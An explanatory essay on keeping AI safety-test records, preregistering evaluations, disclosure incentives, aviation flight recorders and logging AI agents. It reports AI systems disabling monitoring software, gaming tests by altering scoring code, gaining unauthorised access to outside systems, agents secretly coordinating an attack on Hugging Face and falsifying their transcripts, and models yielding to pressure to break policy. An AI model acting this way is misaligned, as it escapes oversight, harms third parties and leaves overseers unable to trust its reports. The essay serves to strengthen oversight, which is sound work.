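AI developers can switch outcomes more easily than medical researchers can. A developer can repeat a test within minutes, and nobody outside the company learns of the earlier attempts unless someone records them.

### What an evaluation produces

A complete evaluation record has seven parts. The table lists them for the invented case, in which a model switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 200 runs. After an engineer reworded the instructions, the model did this in none of 200 more runs.

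| Part | What the developer keeps | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The question, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure | 200 runs, and what the team will do if the model disables monitoring even once |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint and any safeguards around it | The checkpoint tested nine days before release |
| Prompts and tools | The full instructions, the software the model can use, and settings such as time limits | Both wordings of the instructions |
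| Runs | Every attempt, including those that crashed or that staff discarded | All 400, plus any trial runs |
| Transcripts | The full log of each run | What the model did and wrote before it switched off the monitor |
| Scores | Each result, with the scoring rules and the grader's decision | 4 failures, then none |
| Judgment | Who concluded what, and which evidence they had read | The manager's reason for blaming the wording |

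People have to write the plan and the judgment themselves, and note facts about the set-up that may not be obvious from a log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example from a cybersecurity test. The testers told the AI agents that they were solving security tasks, but did not explicitly tell them that this was an evaluation. An investigator would want to know that, because a model may behave better when it knows someone is testing it.

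Outsiders see very little of the record. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval* that recent cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about why the developers chose the tests they reported and whether they ran others. Blog posts can contain even less. Google's December 2024 post about Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a safety review but gave no concrete findings, detailed red-teaming procedures or benchmarks, according to *EvalCards* (2025).

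*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published information lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group both reported a result, outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied 0.0%. The audit covers benchmarks of every kind, not only safety tests, and a developer's private files may be much fuller. But where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time, and readers would need the missing settings to find out why.

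### How a team can choose its result

Suppose a model disables its monitor in 2% of runs, though nobody knows this, and the company will release the model if the observed rate is 1% or lower. The team plans 300 runs, so the model passes if it disables the monitor in three or fewer. The chance of that is about 15%.

The team can improve these odds without falsifying anything. It might look at the results after every 100 runs and stop as soon as the rate is low enough. It might also try three wordings of the instructions and report the best result. The figures below assume that the wording makes no difference to the model.

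| Procedure | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| One wording, 300 runs | 15% |
| One wording, stopping at 100, 200 or 300 runs if the rate is 1% or lower | 45% |
| Three wordings, 300 runs each, reporting the best | 38% |
| Three wordings with early stopping, reporting the best | 84% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Readers couldn't tell from the published score alone which procedure the team had used. An inspector with a record of every run could combine the runs and would probably get a figure much closer to 2%.

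Real tests involve far more choices than three wordings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying choices such as the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar problem in safety tests when it studied the effect of scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

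A team may have a good reason to change a test, and in the invented case the new wording probably did change the model's behaviour. If the model still failed 2% of the time under the new wording, the chance of 200 clean runs would have been about 1.8% (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). But the manager needed to know which wording customers were more likely to use, and nobody who read only "0 failures in 200 runs" would think to ask.

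### What transcripts revealed about an airline test

Scores can also be wrong because the test itself is faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) examines τ-Bench Airline, which tests AI agents as customer-service staff. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes information in a database, and must follow a written policy. The paper uses results for 13 models, measured by how often an agent completed the same task in all five attempts.

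The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed. They had AI systems read the transcripts and judge whether the grader had been wrong, and then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed: nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

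Agents had reliably completed the equivalent of about 10 of the 50 tasks, and almost all of that credit came from the 25 sound tasks. The flawed tasks had therefore halved the agents' score, from about 40% to about 20%. In a test of a dangerous skill such as hacking, the same kind of error would make a model look safer than it is.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for scores that were too low, so their method was less likely to catch tasks that agents had passed by cheating. Transcripts from other tests have shown agents finding the answers online or altering the code that scored them. Transcripts can also reveal dangerous behaviour that doesn't affect the score. In 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

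Reading transcripts is expensive, and the AI systems that do most of the reading make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from running additional tests. The expense justifies reading selectively, but it does not justify deleting transcripts, because storage is cheap. A transcript of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process, takes up about 4 megabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the 400 transcripts in the invented case would cost about three cents a month, even if they were all that long.

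Developers should have to keep the transcripts of their safety tests. Rerunning a test later may not reproduce a rare failure. If a model fails in 2% of runs, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 50 new runs will contain no failures. Developers worried about privacy or trade secrets could redact transcripts and restrict who reads them, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest.

### Registering a test before running it

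Transcripts show what the model did, but not what the team had planned to measure. To prove what it had planned, a developer would have to put its measurement plan on record before the first run.

Under the protocol by Carro and colleagues, evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a project plan, then deposit all of this in a time-stamped repository. The deposit can be public, or private and shared with a trusted third party. After the test, the evaluators add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Two of the protocol's authors work at the EU's AI Office, but the protocol isn't part of EU law.

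Vaccaro offers a more detailed template for behavioural experiments. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full prompt text, the limit on retries and how they will count refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes four items for safety tests: the categories of harm, the sampling strategy, the decision criteria and the failure rate the test should be able to detect.

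The lower the failure rate a test is meant to detect, the more runs it needs. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 200 runs, the chance is 18%. A developer that registered one in 1,000 as the rate its test should detect couldn't present 200 runs without a failure as a success.

Few evaluators register safety tests in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered its own, and calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has reported using it to speed up evaluations while maintaining their quality. *Reproducibility* (2025) observed that AI conferences and journals don't require registration, and argued that they should. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological tests,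 expects developers to explain what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this in advance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmark tests in January 2026, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes adoption as voluntary. Developers don't need a journal editor's approval to sell to customers, so a regulator would probably have to require registration.

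### Where the comparison with drug trials weakens

Because AI tests are so quick and cheap, a developer could secretly run one first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's registration template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but a dishonest team could lie. Vaccaro also discusses an objection by Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro rightly replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because nothing else slows a team's search for a convenient result.

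*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to prevent researchers from choosing their methods after seeing the results. On 25 March 2026, its researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations and scoring rules, then applied them to six models released after that date. A frontier developer could do something similar by registering its release tests before it finishes training. It would know how earlier checkpoints had scored, but not how the final model would score.

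Developers also revise their tests every week, as they find errors or as models improve, so registering every revision would be as impractical as logging every training decision. Carro and colleagues suggest separating the tests that track progress during development from those for the final model. A developer could register only the tests for the final model and have software log every run of the others. An inspector could then search the log for unreported practice runs of a registered test.

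A registered plan can allow some changes. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers can commit to a rule such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%. Red-teamers improvise, so they can't list their attacks beforehand, but they could register how many people will work, for how long, and what finding would delay the release.

Publishing the plan also creates risks that don't arise in drug trials. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and attackers could learn which dangers the developer hadn't tested for. A regulator could hold the detailed plan privately, while the public sees only the registration date and the general subject.

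### When disclosure discourages testing

A company that must publish bad results may prefer not to look for them. Suppose a test costs c, and what the company learns is worth B to it. With probability q the result is bad, and disclosing it costs the company L in lost sales, lawsuits and delays. The company tests only if

B > c + qL.

Suppose a test costs $2 million, knowing the result is worth $10 million to the company, and the probability of a bad result is 10%. If the company can keep the result private, it tests, because the knowledge is worth more than the test costs. If it must publish and a bad result would cost it $50 million, the expected cost of testing is 2 + 0.1 × 50 = $7 million, so it still tests. If a bad result would cost it $200 million, the expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × 200 = $22 million, so it doesn't test.

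In that case, the company would test only if it thought the probability of a bad result was below (10 − 2)/200, or 4%, so the disclosure duty would discourage testing the models most likely to fail.

This assumes that knowledge is worth the same however dangerous the model is. But it is worth more when a fault is likely, because the developer can fix the fault before it causes an accident. If fixing a fault would save the developer $300 million, a 10% chance of finding one makes the knowledge worth $30 million, and the developer tests even though disclosure makes testing more expensive. Disclosure therefore deters testing mainly when other people would bear most of the cost of an accident.

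In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984 working paper, published as an article in 1985), Matthews and Postlewaite studied this problem for firms that can test for free. Even when testing is free, the company in the simple model above won't test unless B exceeds qL.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compared the two rules for firms that pay to investigate their products. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news can stay silent, and customers can't tell whether it found a problem or never looked. This makes investigating worth more to firms, so more of them do it. Customers then hear more good news but none of the worst news. Either rule can be better for society.

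In the basic model, the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know the firm will compensate them, so they don't need to know the risk. But they can't rely on full compensation from an AI developer, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer could pay.

Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal if the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating, as a frontier developer almost always does.

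Stricter enforcement doesn't avoid the trade-off. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) shows in a model that it reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from seeking information. These findings are all theoretical, and frontier developers would run many tests under any rule because they need the results to improve their products. Disclosure duties are most likely to discourage tests that could embarrass a company without helping it sell its products.

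### Compulsory tests with limited disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. No government can, but it can make some tests compulsory. A company that skips one then risks a fine, F, which it expects to pay with probability p. It tests if

B + pF > c + qL.

If a bad result must be public and would cost the developer $200 million, the expected fine has to exceed $12 million to make the developer test. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which would be too small even if detection were certain. If the developer instead had to keep a full record but show it only to a regulator, and a bad result cost it $50 million in repairs and delay, the right-hand side would fall to $7 million and the developer would test without any threat of a fine. If that cost were $100 million,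 an expected fine of just over $2 million would be enough.

A company that has to test can still test badly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer might do 20 runs where 200 were needed. Its chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs would then be about two-thirds, rather than less than 2%. An inspector could catch this by looking at the test plan and the list of runs, so a duty to test needs to come with a duty to record both.

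Confidential disclosure might also make developers more willing to warn others about dangers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI company that withholds warnings because a competitor could infer from them that the company has made progress, and speed up its own research. In this model, paying companies to issue public warnings produces more of them but also makes each one more likely to set off a race. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can greatly reduce the acceleration per warning.

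Secrecy has drawbacks, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns reviews by outside evaluators, warns that if nothing is public, nobody else can judge the quality of a review and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems the review finds. Customers might also keep using a model that the developer and the regulator both know is faulty.

One compromise would be to keep a bad result confidential if the developer fixes the fault before release, and to publish it otherwise. Suppose the developer in the example could fix nine faults in ten, at a cost of $50 million each, and would lose $200 million from publishing the tenth. The expected cost of a bad result would be 0.1 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200) = $6.5 million. Adding the $2 million test brings the total to $8.5 million, which is less than the $10 million the knowledge is worth, so the developer would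 test and have a strong reason to fix any fault it found.

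## Flight recorders

Airlines already work under a similar compromise. US law has required them to record cockpit sound since 1966, and it restricts who may hear the recordings and how they may use them. Investigators get the full recording, while the public gets a written transcript.

### What the two recorders capture

An airliner carries two "black boxes". The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms. The audio often helps to explain why the aircraft did what the data show. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can work out engine speed from engine noise, and judge from the pilots' words whether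 they were tired, distracted or unaware of a problem.

The first American data recorders, which became compulsory in 1958, scratched five values onto metal foil: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. Regulators required more values after accidents that investigators struggled to explain. Two Boeing 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994 after their rudders moved unexpectedly, and neither recorder had stored the rudder's position. The second investigation took more than four years. Airliners built since August 2002 must record 88 values, and many record over a thousand.

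The memory sits inside an armoured case, usually near the tail, which tends to be damaged less in a crash. To be certified, the case must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to find its recorders, but investigators could still read both. Nobody has found the recorders from the Malaysia Airlines flight that disappeared in 2014. A US law passed in 2024 therefore requires some aircraft on long overwater routes to carry technology that lets investigators recover the data without finding the recorders, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents.

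Both recorders run in a loop, replacing the oldest data when the memory is full. Early voice recorders kept only 30 minutes, and later ones two hours. A short loop works well in a serious crash, because the crash cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the final minutes. After a near miss, the aircraft flies on or sits at the gate with its power on, and the recorder keeps running and records over the evidence.

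### Two hours or 25

In July 2017 an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up to land on a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials realised how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the cockpit conversation. The NTSB responded in 2018 by recommending 25-hour voice recorders for both new and existing aircraft. The NTSB (2024) wrote to the FAA that it had identified 33 other events with overwritten audio before that recommendation, and that overwriting had hampered at least 14 more investigations since. Seven of those were into serious runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft or vehicle was on a runway when it shouldn't have been.

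One of the 14 concerned an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit doorway blew out as the aircraft climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The airline instructed crews in its manual to stop the voice recorder after an accident by pulling its circuit breaker, but nobody did so in time. Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy calling the accident a "very chaotic event".

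The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the panel blew out at 17:12 and that the surviving audio begins at 18:31. If the recorder held exactly two hours, it ran until about 20:31, and someone would have had to stop it by 19:12 to save the sound of the blowout. A 25-hour recorder would have extended that deadline to 18:12 the next day.

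The NTSB discovered why the panel had come off, but without the audio it couldn't establish why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to reach each other over the interphone. It therefore couldn't tell whether to recommend better equipment, procedures or training. The NTSB counted more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that overwritten audio had harmed, but that count doesn't measure how often the audio would have changed a finding.

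The cause was in Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing required a "removal record" whenever workers disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted, but nobody made one. The record would have specified the inspection needed afterwards. Investigators reconstructed the timeline from badge logs, interviews and a photograph in a text message that showed some of the bolts missing, but they never established who had opened or closed the panel. The missing evidence was an entry that a person should have written months before the flight, so a longer recording would not have helped. AI developers will have the same problem if they keep every automatic log but let staff skip the entries that explain their decisions.

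Longer recording adds little to the price of a new aircraft. The FAA put the extra cost of a 25-hour unit at $5,209 or less, and the total at $69.7 million over 20 years. Replacing recorders in existing aircraft costs more because the operator has to buy a whole new unit, which costs at least about $25,000. The FAA multiplied this by 23,273 aircraft to get $582 million. The NTSB thought its recommendation covered only about 13,500 aircraft, which at the same price would cost about $338 million. It also pointed out that aircraft can fly for more than 40 years, so a rule for new ones alone would leave the problem in place for decades.

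Congress largely sided with the NTSB. A 2024 statute requires 25-hour recorders in airliners built after 16 May 2025, and in existing airliners by 16 May 2030. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* explains that the 2030 deadline applies even if the agency never writes a rule. The FAA's February 2026 rule extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft such as business jets, with deadlines in 2027 and 2029, but not to older aircraft of that kind. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

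Until airlines replace the old recorders, investigators depend on crews to pull the circuit breaker. The NTSB asked the FAA in 2002 to make this a compulsory checklist item. The FAA issued advice instead, and did so again in July 2026 (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*). The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026) states that following the advice is voluntary. A longer recording loop is the better remedy because it doesn't rely on crews who have just survived an emergency. For the same reason, AI developers' systems should keep logs by default, not only after someone orders a legal hold.

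### Who may hear the recording

Cockpit microphones record pilots at work, which few other professions would accept without conditions. The main international conditions are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, investigators work to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. A country may release cockpit recordings for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

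In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 49* sets most of the limits, and FAA rules add the ban on penalties.

| Who wants the recording | What American rules allow |
|---|---|
| NTSB investigators | All of the audio |
| The public | The relevant parts of a written transcript, but no audio from the NTSB |
| A party to a court case | The audio, if a judge listens privately and decides that the party can't have a fair trial without it |
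| The FAA | Use in investigations, but not to fine pilots or take away their licences |
| The airline | Whatever it likes, as far as the FAA is concerned, once it has its recorder back |

A judge who releases audio must limit its use to the case and seal any part that becomes evidence. Courts sometimes allow release. In the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui over the attacks of 11 September 2001, prosecutors gave the defence recordings from two aircraft, including the hijacked Flight 93, according to a filing published by U.S. Courts. The jury later heard the Flight 93 recording. These rules differ from legal privilege, which can keep a document from investigators altogether.

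WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban on publishing cockpit audio to a Delta Air Lines crash in 1988. While waiting to take off, the crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the conversation would be on the recorder "in case we crash". They then failed to set the wing flaps correctly, and the aircraft crashed. The released audio humiliated the pilots and the airline, and Congress banned such releases. A 1982 act had already limited the use of recordings in court.

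### Reports that pilots volunteer

Recorders reveal little about the many mistakes that never lead to an investigation. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

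The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

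Many airlines also study routine flight data, which they download from a quick access recorder, a separate unit that needs no crash protection. Software checks the data for problems such as approaches that are too fast. Under an approved programme, the FAA doesn't use the data to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. At many airlines, only a union representative can find out which crew was flying. The quick access recorder on the Alaska Airlines aircraft held data from nine flights, and Boeing's engineers used that data to study how the unbolted panel could have crept upwards before it came off.

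American law also limits the disclosure of safety information that is provided voluntarily. *49 USC 1114* (OpenJurist) bars the NTSB from disclosing such information if it finds that disclosure would discourage others from providing it, unless the information relates to the agency's accident investigations. In October 2026, the FAA issued an order protecting certain information that industry groups share (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

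### Does protection buy candour?

Protection from penalties probably does encourage voluntary reports. A pilot who has made a mistake that nobody noticed has little to gain from telling the FAA, and the decision to move the programme to NASA suggests that officials understood this. But the two million reports don't prove that protection increases reporting, because no comparable group of pilots went without it. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file.

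The argument is weaker for cockpit audio, because the recorder runs whether or not pilots trust the system, so protection can affect only what they say. This still matters, because airlines train crews to question each other's decisions aloud, and a first officer who worries about the recording may hesitate to do so. The Teamsters union made this argument against 25-hour recorders, warning that pilots would censor themselves if employers might misinterpret their conversations. Of the 114 submissions on the FAA's proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the union for Atlas Air's pilots said longer recordings would "drastically increase the likelihood" of misuse or unauthorised release. A 25-hour loop can also contain the conversations of several earlier crews not involved in the accident.

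The unions have reason to doubt the protection. One told the FAA that other countries were using recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13. In New Zealand, police went to court to obtain the recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people, and prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter. A jury acquitted him in 2001.

The FAA replied that it had received no reports of its own staff misusing a recording, and that its ban on penalties applies to recordings of any length. It also said it has no authority over what airlines do with the audio, and that pilots should raise such concerns with the airlines. That is a poor answer for pilots who mainly fear their employer. The NTSB has even encouraged airlines to routinely review all available safety data, and suggests that cockpit audio could be useful, as long as the reviews aren't punitive.

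Neither the objections summarised in the FAA's rule nor the FAA's reply includes any measurement of whether pilots speak less freely when recordings are longer. The Delta crew joked about the recorder, so recording alone didn't silence them, but they had not yet seen the effects of publicity. Researchers could compare how freely European crews speak on aircraft with two-hour and 25-hour recorders. They would probably have to use anonymous surveys, because listening to routine conversations would break the promise they were studying.

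The promise also protects individual employees, who face the same danger as the passengers. The case for giving similar protection to an AI developer is weaker, because a company can profit from a risk that falls mostly on others. A fairer version would protect engineers from punishment for mistakes they record, but leave the company liable for the harm.

### What victims and the public lose

Relatives of people who die in a crash may never hear the recording, and if they sue, they can't use the NTSB's report as evidence. They can use individual investigators' factual findings, but must prove the cause with their own experts. Manufacturers and airlines can join the investigation as "parties" and supply technical help, but victims' lawyers can't. Boeing was a party to the Alaska Airlines investigation. In June 2024 it discussed the case with reporters without permission, and the NTSB cut off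 its access to new investigative information.

This arrangement gives investigators expertise they would struggle to find elsewhere, but it favours the companies. Legislators who copy it for AI should give victims a way to obtain the underlying evidence, under a judge's supervision if necessary.

The public loses less, because the NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant conversation. But a transcript can't convey tone of voice. In May 2026 people used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from the crash of UPS Flight 2976, which killed 15 people in Louisville, Kentucky. They worked from spectrograms, images of the sound's frequencies, which the NTSB had published while trying to identify a noise. One man who said he knew nothing about audio did it in about ten minutes. Scott Manley, the engineer and pilot who had first suggested it was possible, thought the crew sounded calmer and more professional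 than they had seemed in the transcript.

Homendy called the posts "disgusting" and said the ban protects privacy, investigations and grieving families. The NTSB temporarily took thousands of investigation files offline, including many unrelated to UPS. An AI developer that publishes a redacted record faces a similar risk, because later software may recover the redacted information.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

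Regulators can list 88 values for a flight data recorder to record because airliners have much in common and engineers understand how they fly. There is no agreed list for AI. A developer can log everything a model reads and writes and still not know why it acted as it did. A list that suits a chatbot may also miss most of what matters in an agent that controls other software.

Investigators also know from a crash when to stop the recorder and where to look. An AI failure may be spread across thousands of customers, none of whom sees enough to recognise it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In that time, a recorder that keeps only the last 25 hours would have erased the evidence and overwritten itself more than 200 times.

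Aviation's bargain also depends on having a safe recipient for the recording. The NTSB has permanent investigators and cannot fine anyone for causing an accident, whereas the state attorneys general who demanded OpenAI's records after the attack on Hugging Face enforce the law. The US has no equivalent of the NTSB for frontier AI, so developers there have good reason to consult a lawyer before handing over an honest account of what went wrong.

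## Logs of AI agents and records of incidents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Engineers have not agreed on an equivalent of aviation's 88 values for agents, but the existing proposals overlap and together make a usable list. Besides logs, investigators need people's written records of what they think went wrong and what they decided to do. OpenAI had extensive logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet in early July its leaders still didn't know what its responders had discovered in late June.

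### What to log

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold gathers the instructions, the earlier steps and any documents the agent has looked up, and sends them to the model. The model outputs its reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. All of this passes through the scaffold, so it is the natural place to keep the log, as Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a blog post for engineers, recommends.

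The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and the agent's queries to any document retrieval system in its minimum list of what to log. These records usually show what an agent did, but not always why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible causes of an incident into faults in the system, such as in its training; features of the context, such as hidden instructions on a web page; and "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

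Suppose a customer tells an agent to clean up a database, and the agent deletes it. The agent's training may have rewarded drastic shortcuts, the agent may have followed malicious instructions on a web page, or it may have taken "clean up" to mean "empty". The delete command looks the same in each case, so an investigator needs a fuller log to tell which explanation is right.

| What to log | What an investigator can learn | In the database example |
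|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What people told the agent and what it read | The words "clean up", and the text of a web page |
| Reasoning | What the agent seemed to be trying to do | "The user wants an empty database" |
| Tool calls and results | What it did and what came back | The delete command and the confirmation |
| System state | What it could reach, and which safeguards were on | Access to the live database, with no backup |
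| Versions | Whether anyone can rerun the task | The checkpoint, scaffold and tool versions |
| Identity | Whose authority it used | The account of an employee who had left |
| Messages | Whether another agent influenced it | A note from a second agent recommending deletion |
| Times | What came before what | The note arrived 40 seconds before the deletion |

The reasoning is valuable but incomplete, because a model trained with a reward like the one introduced on day 41 in the earlier example might omit its plans to cheat.

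System state is the hardest item to capture because it includes everything around the agent that could affect it. A developer can record version numbers for the parts that stay fixed and reload those parts later, but shared systems change while agents use them. For example, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on a shared server, so what an agent found there depended on when it looked.

Accurate timestamps matter for the same reason. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns that a log can be fully connected and still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

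### The log and the incident record

Software writes an AI agent's log whether or not anything has gone wrong. People write an incident record when something looks wrong, and they include their judgement of what happened and how serious it is. The two can be used to correct each other. If a responder misreads an alert, the log can later show what they missed, but it can't show whether anyone read it or how they interpreted it.

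The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories of the EU Code must tell the authorities about a serious incident, including a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and the root cause. Responders will know very little of this on the first day.

An internal record should therefore begin with the first alert and ask for less:

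- what someone noticed, and when;
- which logs they read;
- their best explanation, and how sure they are of it;
- whether the work continues, who decided that, and why;
- whom they told, and which data they have protected from deletion.

Responders should open a record even if they suspect a false alarm, just as chemical companies must record complaints they doubt. Anyone who adds to the record later should leave the original entries unchanged, as in a decision log.

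### What the Hugging Face records contained

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms of their investigation let OpenAI redact the report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit.

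The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message archive, which held about 1.2 million entries, including more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent during the period under investigation. With only the transcripts, it would have been hard to see how the agents organised themselves. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes through several intermediaries.

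OpenAI supplied this material in stages. At first, the investigators thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a phase of the agents' project. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, and they learned that the word was an agent's name. An investigator who receives only a selection of transcripts can make a mistake like this and never discover it.

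Even the full set had gaps, most of them small. Many transcripts lacked a small fraction of the agent's activity, and some messages had gone through channels other than the main archive. The investigators had to reconstruct the times in their charts and warned of small errors. These hardly affect a chart of messages per hour, but when hundreds of agents are sharing discoveries, an error of a few minutes could lead readers to credit the wrong agent with an idea. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

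Other gaps were larger. OpenAI set 26 June as the start of the period under investigation, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. A record of what ended each run would have shown the reason. A transcript can easily omit this information because the cause may lie outside the agent.

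The investigators couldn't run new tests on the model mainly responsible for the attack either. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had stopped all use of the model by 25 July and moved the saved copies to restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution that preserved the copies, but some questions about why the model behaved as it did can't be answered until somebody can run it safely.

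### How two companies' records fitted together

OpenAI's logs didn't immediately lead it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which seemed unrelated at the time.

On 20 July, responders connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. They had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company needed the other's records to make this match.

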